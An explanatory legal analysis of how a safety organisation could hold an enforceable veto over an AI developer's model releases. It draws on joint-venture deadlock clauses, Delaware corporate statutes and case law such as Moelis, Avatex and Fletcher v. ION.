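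To address the price problem, Gardot recommends giving the buyer a reasonable time to arrange finance, and the law firm Foot Anstey's *Joint Ventures* suggests having a third party set the price if one partner could not realistically reverse the offer. Neither remedy solves the lab's problem, because a buy-sell clause favors the partner that expects to earn more from the venture, which is likely to be the one that wants to launch.

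Suppose the lab now has as much money as the cloud company. The whole venture is worth $6 billion to the cloud company, which would launch the model, and $4 billion to the lab, which wouldn't. The cloud company would rather buy the other half than sell its own at any price below $3 billion, while the lab would rather buy only below $2 billion. In the sealed-bid version, which Nadorff and McNeal call a Texas shoot-out, the higher bidder must buy the other's stake. To be confident of keeping the model off the market, the lab would have to bid more than $3 billion for a half it values at $2 billion.

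The launch would normally stay on hold until the sale closed. Merger or foreign-investment reviews could lengthen the wait, and Gardot advises agreeing on a default plan and budget so the venture can operate meanwhile. Many disputes never reach a sale. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Unlocking the Deadlock in Real Estate Joint Ventures* reports that partners often negotiate shoot-out clauses but rarely use them. It suggests that the prospect of a deadlock may be the strongest pressure to settle.

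Put and call options give more control over who leaves. A put option lets its holder make the other partner buy its stake, while a call option lets its holder buy the other partner's. Gardot lists several ways to set the price, including a formula in the agreement, the market value at the time, and an independent expert's valuation. With a put option, the lab could refuse to take part in the launch and leave with a fair payment, but the cloud company could release the model after the sale. The lab would be worse off if the cloud company held a call option, since refusing the launch might prompt the cloud company to buy it out. Under either option, the launch would wait for the share transfer unless an existing plan allowed it.

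A departing lab might keep some influence through its technology. Gardot warns that a partner's licenses may not survive its exit unless the agreement provides for this. If the model depended on software the lab had licensed to the venture, the cloud company might need a new license before launching the model.

### Closing the venture

If no one buys, the partners can dissolve the venture and sell or divide what it owns. Mason Hayes & Curran say winding up can be slow and costly. In the United States, a court may also intervene if the agreement doesn't resolve the dispute. Nadorff and McNeal mention that a court can order an auction between the partners, or appoint a custodian to run the business when a severe division threatens it with irreparable injury. A custodian with full management powers might then have to make the launch decision the partners could not agree on.

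During an orderly winding up, the launch would probably stay on hold, but the lab's protection could end with the venture. The Baker & McKenzie term sheet returns licensed technology at dissolution and leaves a blank for how the partners will divide the intellectual property the venture owns. Unlike a factory, a model's weights can be copied, so each partner could take a copy. The cloud company could then release its copy without asking anyone, unless the lab had secured a promise that outlasted the venture.

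### When the company itself promises

In England, partners can put reserved matters in the company's articles (its public constitution) or in a private shareholders' agreement. If the company itself signs the agreement, part of its promise may be unenforceable. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the leading case, *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation Limited and Others*, in 1992 on an appeal from Northern Ireland.

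Four executives of a brick company agreed with a bank and the company itself that the company would create no new share capital without every party's written consent. The board later proposed a large increase in capital, and one of the executives, Samuel Russell, went to court. The judges held that the company's promise did not bind it, because a company cannot contract out of its power under company law to increase its capital. But the shareholders' agreement with one another about how they would use their own votes was binding as a personal contract.

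A veto over AI releases could survive the ruling, because launching a product is an ordinary business decision and a company's promise not to launch without a partner's consent is probably closer to a commercial contract than to the promise in *Russell*. A promise by the company never to remove the veto from its articles is at greater risk, since the power to amend them also comes from statute. The lab would want the cloud company to promise, as a shareholder, to vote against any such amendment. That promise binds only the cloud company, so the lab would also want anyone who later bought its shares to sign it.

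## Where must a veto be written to be valid?

In Delaware, a veto's validity can depend on which document contains it. Section 141(a) allows exceptions to the board's control in the statute or the charter, but does not list private contracts. Investors and founders have nevertheless put vetoes in contracts for years. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that one founder's contract restricted the board too much, and both the legislature and the state's Supreme Court have since changed the law.

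### Four places to put it

A veto over AI releases could go in the developer's charter, in a stockholder agreement, or in a commercial contract such as a license. If the developer were a limited liability company (LLC), which has members instead of stockholders, the veto could go in the members' operating agreement.

| Document | Who can hold the veto | Who can change it | Public? | Main line of attack |
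|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A class of stockholders, or someone else the charter names | The board and stockholders, plus anyone whose consent the charter requires | Yes | It conflicts with a mandatory law or public policy |
| Stockholder agreement | A current or prospective stockholder, and perhaps an outsider it names | All the parties, unless it provides otherwise | Often not | It conflicts with the charter, or the directors breached their duties |
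| Commercial contract | Anyone who does business with the company | All the parties, unless it provides otherwise | Usually not | It really governs the company, so it belongs in the charter |
| LLC operating agreement | Anyone it names | Whoever it names | Usually not | The holder broke its terms or acted in bad faith |

A veto written into the charter is the hardest to challenge. Laster (2026) explains in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* that a charter can contain almost any term on how the company runs, including limits on the directors' powers, if the term is not contrary to Delaware law. But a company can always amend its charter or rewrite it through a merger, so the veto should cover those steps too, as venture investors' vetoes do. By contrast, changing a contract requires every party's agreement unless the contract provides otherwise.

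A public charter also helps a safety holder, because journalists and customers could find out if a developer removed its release veto. The parties to a private contract could cancel it without anyone else knowing.

An LLC's members have the most freedom to grant a veto. Section 141(a) applies only to corporations, and Delaware's LLC statute lets an operating agreement give rights to someone who has not signed it and require that person's consent to amendments. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both corporations, but a corporation can own an LLC. Goosehead Insurance, the listed company in Laster's 2026 case, owns little except a controlling stake in the LLC that runs its business. A developer could keep its models in an LLC in the same way and give a nonprofit a veto in the operating agreement. The veto would also have to stop the parent from training its next model outside the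 LLC.

LLC drafters once had a further advantage because they could make unapproved acts incurably void simply by calling them void in the operating agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted this in a 2018 case about a sales agreement, but Laster reports that the legislature has since abolished this kind of voidness.

### The Moelis case

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. The day before the shares began trading, he and the company signed a stockholder agreement that required the board to get his written approval for 18 kinds of action, including renaming the company. Some were actions that venture investors also veto, such as mergers and charter amendments. Others were closer to daily management, including the annual budget, any material contract, the appointment of senior officers, and any new line of business that needed more than $20 million.

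At first the agreement added little to Moelis's power, because he had 96.8 percent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). It mattered more once his share fell below half, because he kept the vetoes. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach bought shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023, arguing that the agreement violated section 141(a).

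The company replied that every contract limits a board. An exclusive supply contract stops a company from buying elsewhere, and a loan agreement may penalize it for paying dividends. The company argued that if those contracts are legal, this agreement was too. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, answered that courts can tell a commercial contract from an arrangement for governing a company, even if some cases are close. This agreement had no underlying commercial deal. Its only parties were the company, Moelis and three entities he controlled. Most of its terms bound the board rather than the company, and the board could not terminate it.

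Laster then considered whether the terms removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment, a test from a 1956 case. He held that the 18 approval requirements together did so. Calling them vetoes would not have changed the result, because the board would still have been proposing options for Moelis to accept or reject.

Laster did not decide whether a shorter list would have been valid. A list containing only a veto over releases would be much shorter, but at a company that mainly sells AI models, that veto could cover some of the board's most important decisions. Laster held that Moelis could legally have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter, or through preferred stock with the same rights.

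The ruling alarmed many company lawyers. Neff, Gerber and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, write that it cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements. The legislature responded by amending the corporation statute to add section 122(18), which expressly allows such contracts. The section took effect on August 1, 2024. Zeberkiewicz (2024), in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, writes that it covers contracts signed before or after that date, but not lawsuits already pending. The Moelis appeal therefore continued under the old law.

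On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision without ruling on whether the agreement was proper. It asked instead whether the disputed terms were void or voidable. A void term never has any effect, so a challenger can attack it at any time. A voidable term is effective until a court sets it aside, and the company can ratify it or defend it by showing that the challenger waited too long.

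Under the court's test, a term is voidable if the company had some lawful way to achieve the same result. The court relied on an older case in which a company gave two days' notice of a meeting, although its bylaws required ten. The decisions made at that meeting were only voidable, because the company could have made them lawfully by giving proper notice. Moelis's vetoes were likewise voidable, because the company could have put them in its charter.

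The pension fund's delay then decided the case. Under the doctrine of laches, a court can reject a claim brought after an unreasonable delay. The court used three years as a guide, counting from the signing in 2014. The fund had sued about six years too late, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The fund argued that the violation was continuing, but the court held that the violation occurred at the signing and only its effects continued.

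Stockholders can still challenge a particular use of a veto after three years. Cooley distinguishes such an "as-applied" challenge from a "facial" one, which attacks the term itself.

On May 7, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the Moelis ruling to three more consent rights in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*. BRP had granted them to its earlier owners when it went public in October 2019, and a stockholder, Ruby Wagner, sued more than three years later. She conceded that her facial challenge was too late but argued that she had also brought an as-applied challenge. The court disagreed because her complaint did not allege that anyone had exercised the rights.

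A safety holder is more likely to face an as-applied challenge because it would intend to use its veto. Suppose a nonprofit signs an agreement in 2027 and first blocks a launch in 2031. By then, a stockholder would normally be too late to challenge the veto itself, but could still sue over the decision to block the launch.

Before the Supreme Court's reversal, BRP and Goosehead both agreed to weaken their vetoes after stockholders sued. BRP could act without consent if its independent directors unanimously decided, in good faith, that the action was best for the company and its stockholders. Goosehead's settlement, which Laster approved on June 30, 2026, lets the board act without consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require doing so.

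Either exception could return the decision on a disputed AI launch to the directors. BRP's version requires unanimity, so one independent director who shared the nonprofit's concern could keep the veto in force. Goosehead's version doesn't, but the nonprofit could ask a court whether overriding the veto had been necessary.

### What section 122(18) allows

Section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* applies "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It lets a company promise a stockholder that it will restrict its own actions, that it will get approval from "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking a specified action, or that it or someone else will take or avoid an action.

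Section 122(18) lets a company agree to get approval before acting, which would cover a release veto, but it also lets a company promise to act, which could work against safety. A developer might promise a large investor that it will launch a model by June, and also promise a nonprofit that it will not launch without the nonprofit's consent. If the nonprofit refused, the developer would have to break one of the contracts. Putting the veto in the charter would prevent this conflict, because section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable against the company to the extent that it conflicts with the charter.

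The same rule could harm a nonprofit that relies on a contract, since a later charter amendment might conflict with its veto. Moelis's and Goosehead's lists both covered charter amendments, and a contractual release veto should cover them too. But the standard charter statement that the board manages the company does not count as a conflict. Section 122(18) also bars a contract from doing anything that would be illegal in a charter.

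The company must make the contract with a current or prospective stockholder, or with a beneficial owner, such as someone whose shares a broker holds. The statute sets no minimum stake. The other party must be acting in its capacity as a stockholder, so an ordinary supply contract probably doesn't fall under the section just because the supplier owns a few shares.

The company must also receive something in return, and the board determines the minimum. This requirement is easy to meet. Zeberkiewicz, whose law firm helped draft the amendments, explains that the board need not fix an amount if the agreement clearly gives the company something. Persuading a stockholder to act, or not to act, can be enough. A foundation that already owned shares could offer to vote for a restructuring in exchange for a release veto.

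Directors' fiduciary duties still apply. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* warns that stockholders can challenge actions taken under a valid agreement as breaches of those duties. At a PBC, the safe harbor for balancing decisions should protect informed, disinterested directors who grant a safety veto. Zeberkiewicz notes that the section does not expressly let the agreement bind individual directors as directors. If they launched a model despite the veto, the veto holder's contract claim would be against the company.

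### The dispute over the new law

The main objection to section 122(18) is that it lets a board sign a stockholder agreement without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment requires. The agreement then binds later boards, which cannot change it without the holder's consent. The plaintiff in *Moelis* called this the "Dead-Hand Problem."

It also allows founders to sell most of their shares without giving up their vetoes. Goosehead's founders and other early owners kept theirs as long as they held at least 10 percent of the stock. In 2022 the company appointed the founders' 30-year-old son as chief financial officer, and its stock price fell more than 21 percent in a day. The founders' group could also nominate most of the board, so the appointment is better evidence about their overall control than about their vetoes. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), on the DealLawyers.com blog, calls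 the legislature's amendments "significant & controversial." Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Opinion Channels Musk, Skirts Merits Ruling* (2026) criticizes the Supreme Court, which it describes as eager to satisfy a powerful controlling shareholder.

Defenders argue that companies and investors should be free to make their own bargains. Hiatt (2025), in a comment for the University of Chicago Business Law Review, takes this view and notes that such agreements are very popular. The Moelis agreement was also public, so people who bought shares later could factor it into the price they paid. That argument is weaker when a board signs a new agreement that existing stockholders did not expect.

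Laster's 2026 opinion weakens the dead-hand objection. A charter can require a particular class of stock, or even every stockholder, to approve an amendment, so a company can lock in a veto nearly as firmly through its charter as through a contract. The remaining objection is that stockholders did not vote on the contract. The lock's main attraction for a safety holder is that a later board under commercial pressure could not remove the veto.

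### Could a nonprofit with no shares hold the veto?

Probably, although each route has a weakness. Suppose a foundation that owns no stock in the developer wants a veto over its releases.

A plain contract needs only the company's agreement, but section 122(18) would not cover it because the foundation is not a stockholder. A challenger could still use the test from Laster's 2024 ruling, which the Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected. Under that test, as McCarter & English explain, the inquiry under section 141(a) ends if the contract is not an internal governance arrangement. The contract is less likely to count as one because the foundation is an outsider, but a contract containing only a veto would look like governance. A law-firm memo on Publicnow quotes the court's distinction between terms where "governance is the point" and those that protect a commercial bargain.

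The foundation would therefore do better to attach the veto to a genuine deal, such as licensing a valuable dataset on condition that the developer releases no model trained on it without the foundation's approval. The contract should bind the company not to release the model, rather than the board not to approve the release. This veto would be easier to defend, but the developer could avoid it by training the next model on other data. If a court did treat the contract as governance, the veto would probably be voidable, because the company could have put it in the charter. The three-year limit would then help the foundation.

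Section 122(18) might cover the foundation's veto if a friendly stockholder signs the contract. The company has to make the contract with a stockholder, but the "persons or bodies" whose approval the contract requires do not obviously have to be stockholders. The section lists directors and stockholders as examples of who "may" be included. An employee who owns shares could therefore sign an agreement that requires the foundation's approval. This reading is untested, because *Moelis* and the two later cases all concerned vetoes that owners held themselves. The foundation would also need its own right to enforce the agreement and to refuse amendments, because otherwise the employee and the company could cancel it together.

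A veto is stronger in a charter than in a contract. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give the board's powers to other "person or persons," without requiring them to be directors or stockholders. Laster's 2024 opinion cites a 1966 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel resolve board deadlocks. The developer's stockholders would have to approve the foundation's veto. Their approval would answer the main objection to contractual vetoes, but requiring it could make the veto much harder to obtain.

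If the charter gives the foundation some of the board's powers, the foundation might also take on the board's fiduciary duties, and would then have to consider the stockholders' interests before refusing a launch. Some lawyers have argued this, as did the pension fund in the *Moelis* appeal. Laster concludes that the Supreme Court implicitly rejected the argument, but the court did not discuss it, so a later court could disagree. The drafters could reduce the risk by limiting what the company may do without the foundation's consent, instead of transferring the board's power over releases to the foundation.

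Technical details could go in a separate agreement that the charter refers to. Goodwin (2024) notes that this makes terms easier to amend. The parties could then update the required safety tests without a stockholder vote each time, although they could weaken the tests just as easily.

The foundation could avoid several of these problems by accepting one share. Taft's *Moelis Decision Shakes Up Governance and Management of Delaware Corporations* describes a "golden" preferred share that carries governance rights but no economic interest. Its terms automatically become part of the charter. As a stockholder, the foundation should be able to act in its own interest when it vetoes a launch. It could also sign a backup contract under section 122(18). This is probably the best route for a nonprofit that wants a veto without a financial stake.

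Some boards can issue such a share without a new stockholder vote, because the charter already lets them create preferred stock and set its terms. Venture investors may still have to consent under their own protective provisions. The charter must also let the board set voting rights. In the late 1980s, the medical company STAAR Surgical gave its chief executive preferred stock with extra votes, although its charter did not let the board grant them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the votes were void, even though he had guaranteed the company's debt in return. Laster thinks the votes would be voidable under the 2026 test. The foundation should still check the developer's charter before it accepts the share.

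## How do courts decide whether a veto has been triggered?

Delaware judges apply a valid veto only to the actions its words cover, so it can fail to prevent what its holder wanted to stop. A company that cannot act in one way will often find another legal way to get the same result.

### Special rights must be clear

A charter must state expressly and clearly any right that distinguishes preferred stock from common stock, and judges will not presume or imply one. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court based this rule on the words "stated and expressed" in section 151(a). The court also reasoned that many charters share the same standard phrases, so a loose reading of one would leave investors in other companies unsure what their own terms meant.

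Lawyers often call this approach strict construction. The 1998 judges kept the rule but disapproved of the label, which they thought better suited to penalties and forfeitures. They also mentioned a doctrine under which judges read a hopelessly ambiguous term against the company that drafted it if the term could mislead a reasonable investor. This doctrine is a last resort and assumes that the company wrote the words, so holders of negotiated vetoes can seldom use it. A foundation that negotiated its own veto over AI releases would probably get no help from it.

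### Warner: the merger did the harm

By 1989 the media company Time had bought about half of Warner Communications' common stock, and it planned to get the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. A company called BHC owned all of Warner's Series B preferred stock, which the merger would replace with a new Time preferred stock. Time and Warner accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the exchange would harm BHC.

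BHC relied on two clauses in Warner's charter that each required a two-thirds vote. The first applied to any step that would "alter or change any rights, preferences or limitations of the Preferred Stock" and hurt its holders. The second applied to any move to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that hurt the Series B. BHC argued that the merger would trigger both, since it would swap one security for another and Warner would then delete the Series B terms from its charter.

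In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), Chancellor Allen ruled that BHC had no vote. He reasoned that deleting the terms of stock that no longer existed harmed nobody, and that the harm came from converting BHC's shares under section 251, the part of the corporation statute that governs mergers. The words "alter or change" closely followed section 242(b)(2), which gives a class of stock a vote on harmful charter amendments but not on mergers. Allen thought it very unlikely that expert drafters would have copied that language if they had wanted a vote on mergers. They had also dealt with mergers in another clause, which gave the Series B a vote if a merger left it ranking behind other stock.

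The ruling rests on the doctrine of independent legal significance. A company that follows one section of the statute does not also have to satisfy another section that would make the same result harder to reach. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024) gives the classic example. In 1936, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not amend its charter to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred stockholders. Four years later, the same court let a company cancel such dividends through a merger.

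Allen admitted that his reading left the first clause with almost no effect, which judges normally try to avoid, but he saw no reading that would give every clause a purpose.

### Avatex: six more words

In April 1998, Avatex was in poor financial health. It created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced a plan to merge into it. Avatex would disappear, Xetava would take over its name, and the preferred stockholders would exchange all their shares for about 73 percent of the new common stock. Some of them sued, claiming that the preferred stock represented all of the company's value and that holders of the "First Series" had a right to vote separately on the merger.

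The trial judge followed *Warner* and ruled for the company, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because of one phrase. The table compares the First Series clause with BHC's second clause.

| Part of the clause | Warner | Avatex | Did the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | "amend, alter or repeal" | "amendment, alteration or repeal" | No |
| How the company does it | Nothing | "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, it decided the case |
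| What the act changes | Any provision of the charter or bylaws | Any provision of the charter | No |
| The harm | "affect adversely" the stock's rights or its holders | "materially and adversely affect" the same | No, both courts assumed enough harm |
| Who must consent | Two thirds of the Series B | Two thirds of the First Series | No |

Avatex argued that the extra phrase covered only mergers in which Avatex survived with an amended charter. The judges rejected this because of the word "consolidation." In a consolidation, a new company replaces all the companies involved, so no old charter survives to be amended. The word would have been pointless unless the clause also covered transactions that eliminated the charter. The merger into Xetava would eliminate Avatex's charter, and the judges held that this amounted to repealing it. In *Warner* only the conversion of the shares had caused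 the harm, but here the repeal caused it too.

The stockholders had also pointed out that Time was making a real acquisition, whereas Avatex was merging with an empty shell to get rid of their rights. The judges did not consider the purpose of the merger. On their reasoning, Avatex would have won if the Warner wording had applied, however obvious its plan was.

Avatex had created two other kinds of preferred stock, and the judges used their terms to show drafters the alternatives. The Series A terms gave holders a vote on amendments but didn't mention mergers, so those holders had no vote on this one. Holders of the Second Series, of which no shares were outstanding, would have had a vote on nearly every merger. The First Series fell in between, because its holders accepted that they would have no vote if a merger gave them the same security in a new company or paid them cash. The cash exception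 would be a risk for a foundation with a golden share, since a merger could pay it a few dollars for the share and end its veto. To prevent that, the foundation would need wording like the Second Series'.

Naming each route to a harmful change, as the NVCA charter does, works better than a vague catch-all. In 1992 the Court of Chancery held that a clause covering harmful changes "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise" gave preferred stockholders no vote on a merger that cashed them out.

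### Benchmark: a merger designed around a veto

Juniper Financial, a credit card company, used a merger because some of its investors held a veto. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had put $25 million into Juniper's Series A and Series B preferred stock in 2000. The next year CIBC, a Canadian bank, invested $145 million in Series C stock, which ranked ahead of both. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million to satisfy its banking regulators. Only CIBC would provide it, in exchange for Series D stock that would also rank ahead of Benchmark's.

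According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Juniper first considered amending its charter to create the new stock. When it realized the junior investors could block the amendment, it set up a subsidiary to merge into Juniper and made the charter changes part of the merger. The plan would cut the junior investors' combined claim in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million and their stake from about 29 percent to 7 percent.

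Benchmark asked for an injunction the week before the merger, relying on several phrases in Juniper's charter. One gave each junior series a vote on any act that would "materially adversely change" its "rights, preferences and privileges." Vice Chancellor Noble held that this wording, like Warner's, covered only charter amendments. Juniper had adopted its charter after *Avatex*, so he expected its drafters to know which words to add to cover a merger.

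Another clause required the junior investors' consent before Juniper could "authorize or issue" senior stock. This wording did not resemble the statute's, and Noble called Benchmark's argument "appealing and rational." But he held that general words about authorizing stock did not cover stock authorized through a merger. The next clause in the charter did mention mergers, and Benchmark's representative knew that investors sometimes negotiate for the right to vote on them.

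Benchmark had a stronger argument under the word "issue." Juniper would issue the Series D shares after the merger, under a separate purchase agreement, so the merger cases did not apply and holders of the new junior stock would have a vote. But Benchmark had earlier agreed to let CIBC waive that vote, unless the waiver would diminish the junior investors' "financial or economic rights." Noble thought issuing senior stock might not technically diminish those rights, because the terms of the junior stock would stay the same. He found the exception ambiguous and held that Benchmark was unlikely to win on it. He refused the injunction, partly because Juniper urgently needed the money.

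### Greenmont: converting the veto away

The investors in Mary's Gone Crackers, a maker of gluten-free baked goods, had apparently learned from Avatex. The company's charter required the consent of a Series B majority for twelve kinds of action, "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise." These included any amendment to the charter and "any agreement or action that alters or changes" the special rights of the Series B, and the drafters repeated the reference to mergers in the second of these. Greenmont Capital had paid $1 million for five million Series B shares in 2007 and later owned about 7.4 million.

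Under the same charter, all preferred stock would convert automatically into common stock if holders of 51 percent of it, counting Series A and Series B together, voted for conversion. The company had authorized about 15 million Series A shares and 12.4 million Series B shares. If all of them were outstanding, Series A holders had nearly 55 percent of the preferred stock and could convert all of it without any Series B votes.

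In February 2012 the company asked for votes only from preferred holders who had indicated they would support a conversion. Greenmont was not one of them. On February 17 the company reached 51 percent, and later that day the board removed the preferred stock's terms from the charter.

In *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc* (2012), Vice Chancellor Parsons of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected Greenmont's argument that the automatic conversion of its Series B stock altered its rights by eliminating them. Automatic conversion was already one of the stock's terms, so using it did not change them. The twelve actions that required Series B consent included one described elsewhere in the charter, a change in the number of authorized shares, so the drafters could have listed conversion too. The charter amendment that followed the conversion was also valid, because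 the veto lasted only while Series B shares were outstanding and none remained.

Parsons conceded that Greenmont's reading made sense, but he thought the charter's clear language ruled it out. Paul, Weiss' *Effectuation or Alteration* (2012), a law firm's memo on the case, explains that judges generally look at each act as it occurs, rather than the combined result of related acts.

A safety holder with a perfect list of vetoed actions could still lose its veto in the same way. If its share were in the same class as the venture funds' preferred stock, the funds might vote to convert the whole class. To prevent this, the charter would have to exempt the holder's share from any conversion the holder had not agreed to.

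### Trade Desk: leaving for Nevada

The vote in *Gunderson* belonged to all stockholders rather than to a preferred class. In 2024, The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to reincorporate from Delaware to Nevada. Article X of its charter required a two-thirds vote to "amend or repeal, or adopt any provision" inconsistent with certain articles. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49 percent of the votes, so a simple majority was almost certain, but two thirds would have needed much more support.

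The board proposed a statutory conversion, which turns a Delaware corporation directly into a different entity and required only a majority vote. Stephen Gunderson, a stockholder, argued that replacing the Delaware charter with a Nevada one would repeal the protected articles. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that Article X applied only to charter amendments. Gunderson's lawyer had already conceded that the company could have made the same move by merger without a two-thirds vote.

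The legislature had foreseen part of this problem. In 2022, when it lowered the vote needed for a conversion from every share to a majority, it provided that older restrictions on mergers would also apply to conversions. This rule covers the charters of companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, and stockholder agreements in effect by that date. It did not help Gunderson, because Article X did not restrict mergers either. The charter of an AI developer incorporated on or after that date would need to name conversions for a veto to cover them.

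The rule also applies to vetoes in LLC agreements. In a 2022 case that the *Gunderson* opinion cites, an investor had a right to consent to any change in an LLC's board of managers. The judge held that this right gave the investor no vote on a merger, because the clause did not mention mergers.

Courts sometimes read broad wording broadly. Delaware's statute on asset sales covers a "sale, lease or exchange" of substantially all of a company's assets. In another 2022 case, a charter gave a class of stockholders a vote on a "sale, lease or other disposition" of the company's assets or intellectual property. The state's Supreme Court held that "other disposition" was broader than the statute's wording, so the statute did not limit the vote. But in 2013 the same court held that a charter restricting any "merger, business combination, or similar transaction" did not cover the purchase of a holding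 company that owned 38 percent of the buyer's own stock. The judges reasoned that the holding company was inert and so was not a "business."

### The implied covenant of good faith

Delaware law adds an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing to every contract, including corporate charters. Judges use it to fill gaps the parties did not foresee, by adding the term they would clearly have agreed to if they had considered the issue. The covenant cannot override the written terms or improve a bargain that one party now regrets.

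These limits explain why the implied covenant rarely helps the holder of a badly worded veto. Drafters have long been able to foresee that a company might use a merger to get around a veto. By 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court had told them which words to add, and later judges have assumed that they know this. If the words are missing, a judge will probably conclude that the holder did not ask for them or asked and was refused. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected Gunderson's claim under the covenant. It held that the legislature had already dealt with the risk of conversions, and saw no reason to imply a restriction on conversions that would not apply to mergers.

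The covenant might be slightly more useful to a safety holder, because AI changes faster than corporate law. Suppose a contract signed in 2027 covers every known way of making a model available, and in 2031 the developer uses one that nobody had imagined. The holder could then point to a genuine gap in the contract. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had released the model through a subsidiary, since lawyers have known about that kind of evasion for decades.

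Stockholders can also argue that directors treated them unfairly, even if the charter allowed what the directors did. The rulings on Avatex, Juniper and Trade Desk left such claims undecided. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so a foundation that sued over the loss of its veto would have trouble basing its claim on the danger to the public.

### Should judges read a safety veto strictly?

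The best reason to read vetoes strictly is that other investors rely on the company's written terms when they put money in. CIBC invested $145 million in Juniper after long negotiations over what the junior investors could block. If a judge had extended Benchmark's veto to mergers because that seemed fair, CIBC would have lost something it had paid for. Benchmark, which managed more than $2 billion and had made about 50 investments in preferred stock in five years, could have asked for wording that covered mergers. Predictable rulings also let a company know before it acts whose consent it needs.

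However, strict reading rewards evasion. The holder has to predict every route when it signs, while the company can study the finished text and pick whichever route the drafters missed, as Juniper openly did. Judges can also consider a plan as a whole. In a 2007 limited partnership case, a Delaware judge treated an amendment and a merger as a single transaction, although the *Gunderson* opinion confines that ruling to its own facts.

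The case for reading a veto strictly seems stronger when the veto protects only its holder's money. The investor that loses is usually the one that accepted the wording, and it can charge for the risk or spread it over many companies. The people whom a safety veto protects had no chance to negotiate for words like "by merger, consolidation or otherwise," so if they are harmed, the foundation's failure to hire better lawyers is a poor justification. Other investors also have less reason to object to a broad reading of a safety veto, because someone who buys shares knowing that a foundation must approve releases can hardly claim to have relied on the company's freedom to get around that requirement.

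The argument against reading a safety veto strictly is stronger when a company has chosen a course of action to avoid asking for consent than when the parties disagree about what the veto covers, such as whether a minor update counts as a release. A generous reading in the second case could let the holder interfere with ordinary business, which would make investors less willing to grant safety vetoes.

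None of these cases involved a veto meant to protect outsiders, so a safety holder should expect the usual rule, but it can ask for a clause requiring judges to look at results. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that drafters can put substance ahead of form if they use clear, express language. For example, a separate article of Trade Desk's charter gave each class of common stock a vote on certain mergers and on "any other transaction having an effect on stockholders substantially similar" to a merger's. The judge counted that article against Gunderson because it showed that the drafters knew how to write such a clause and had not done so in Article X.

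## What happens when a veto is ignored or misused?

Even a clearly worded veto cannot physically stop a company, so if a developer launches a model without the foundation's consent, the foundation has to go to court. It could ask for several remedies. An injunction orders the company not to take an action, or to stop one already under way. A declaration establishes that an act was invalid. Unwinding restores the earlier position, for example by canceling new shares and returning the buyer's money. Damages compensate the veto holder for its loss but leave the act in place.

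Judges do not always grant the remedy a veto holder wants. The hedge fund Fletcher International asked a Delaware court to undo a loan that breached its veto. About four years later, it received less than half a percent of the damages it had claimed.

### A consent worth $300,000

Between 2005 and 2008, Fletcher paid $70 million for preferred stock in ION Geophysical, which sells technology to oil explorers. The stock's terms required Fletcher's consent before any wholly owned ION subsidiary issued a security.

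By the fall of 2009, ION was close to bankruptcy. It agreed to form a joint venture with BGP, a subsidiary of a Chinese state oil company, in a deal that would bring ION at least $195 million. The Bank of China lent ION $40 million to keep it going until the deal closed. A Luxembourg subsidiary of ION borrowed $10 million of this by issuing a note that the lender could convert into ION stock. ION did not ask for Fletcher's consent to the note.

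ION announced the deal on October 23, 2009. Fletcher sued a month later, and a month after that asked the court to hold the note unenforceable until Fletcher had consented. On March 24, 2010, the day before the deal was due to close, the judge found that ION had probably breached the veto but refused an injunction. Strine (2013), in *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation*, lists the judge's reasons. An injunction could have stopped the whole deal and caused ION to default on its debts, and Fletcher had been slow to act. Money could also compensate Fletcher, because a court could later work out what ION would have paid for Fletcher's consent.

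The next day BGP, which had taken over the notes, converted them into ION stock. By the time the judge formally ruled in May that ION had breached the veto, the subsidiary's note no longer existed. This case led NVCA's drafters to add "null and void ab initio" to their model charter.

Only the amount of damages remained for trial. Contract damages should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. ION would have kept its promise by asking for consent, so the court had to decide what price the two sides would have agreed on for that consent if they had negotiated in October 2009.

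Fletcher claimed that it would have obtained a higher dividend, a lower conversion price and a right to have its stock redeemed, which it valued at $78 million. It argued that ION was desperate and would have agreed to anything. Strine replied that ION could not have agreed alone. ION's existing lenders would have had to approve the higher dividend, and the lower conversion price would have diluted BGP's new stake. The lenders and BGP both had more bargaining power than Fletcher, which had about two thirds of its portfolio in ION and would probably have failed if ION had. Fletcher's veto also covered only the loan, not the joint venture.

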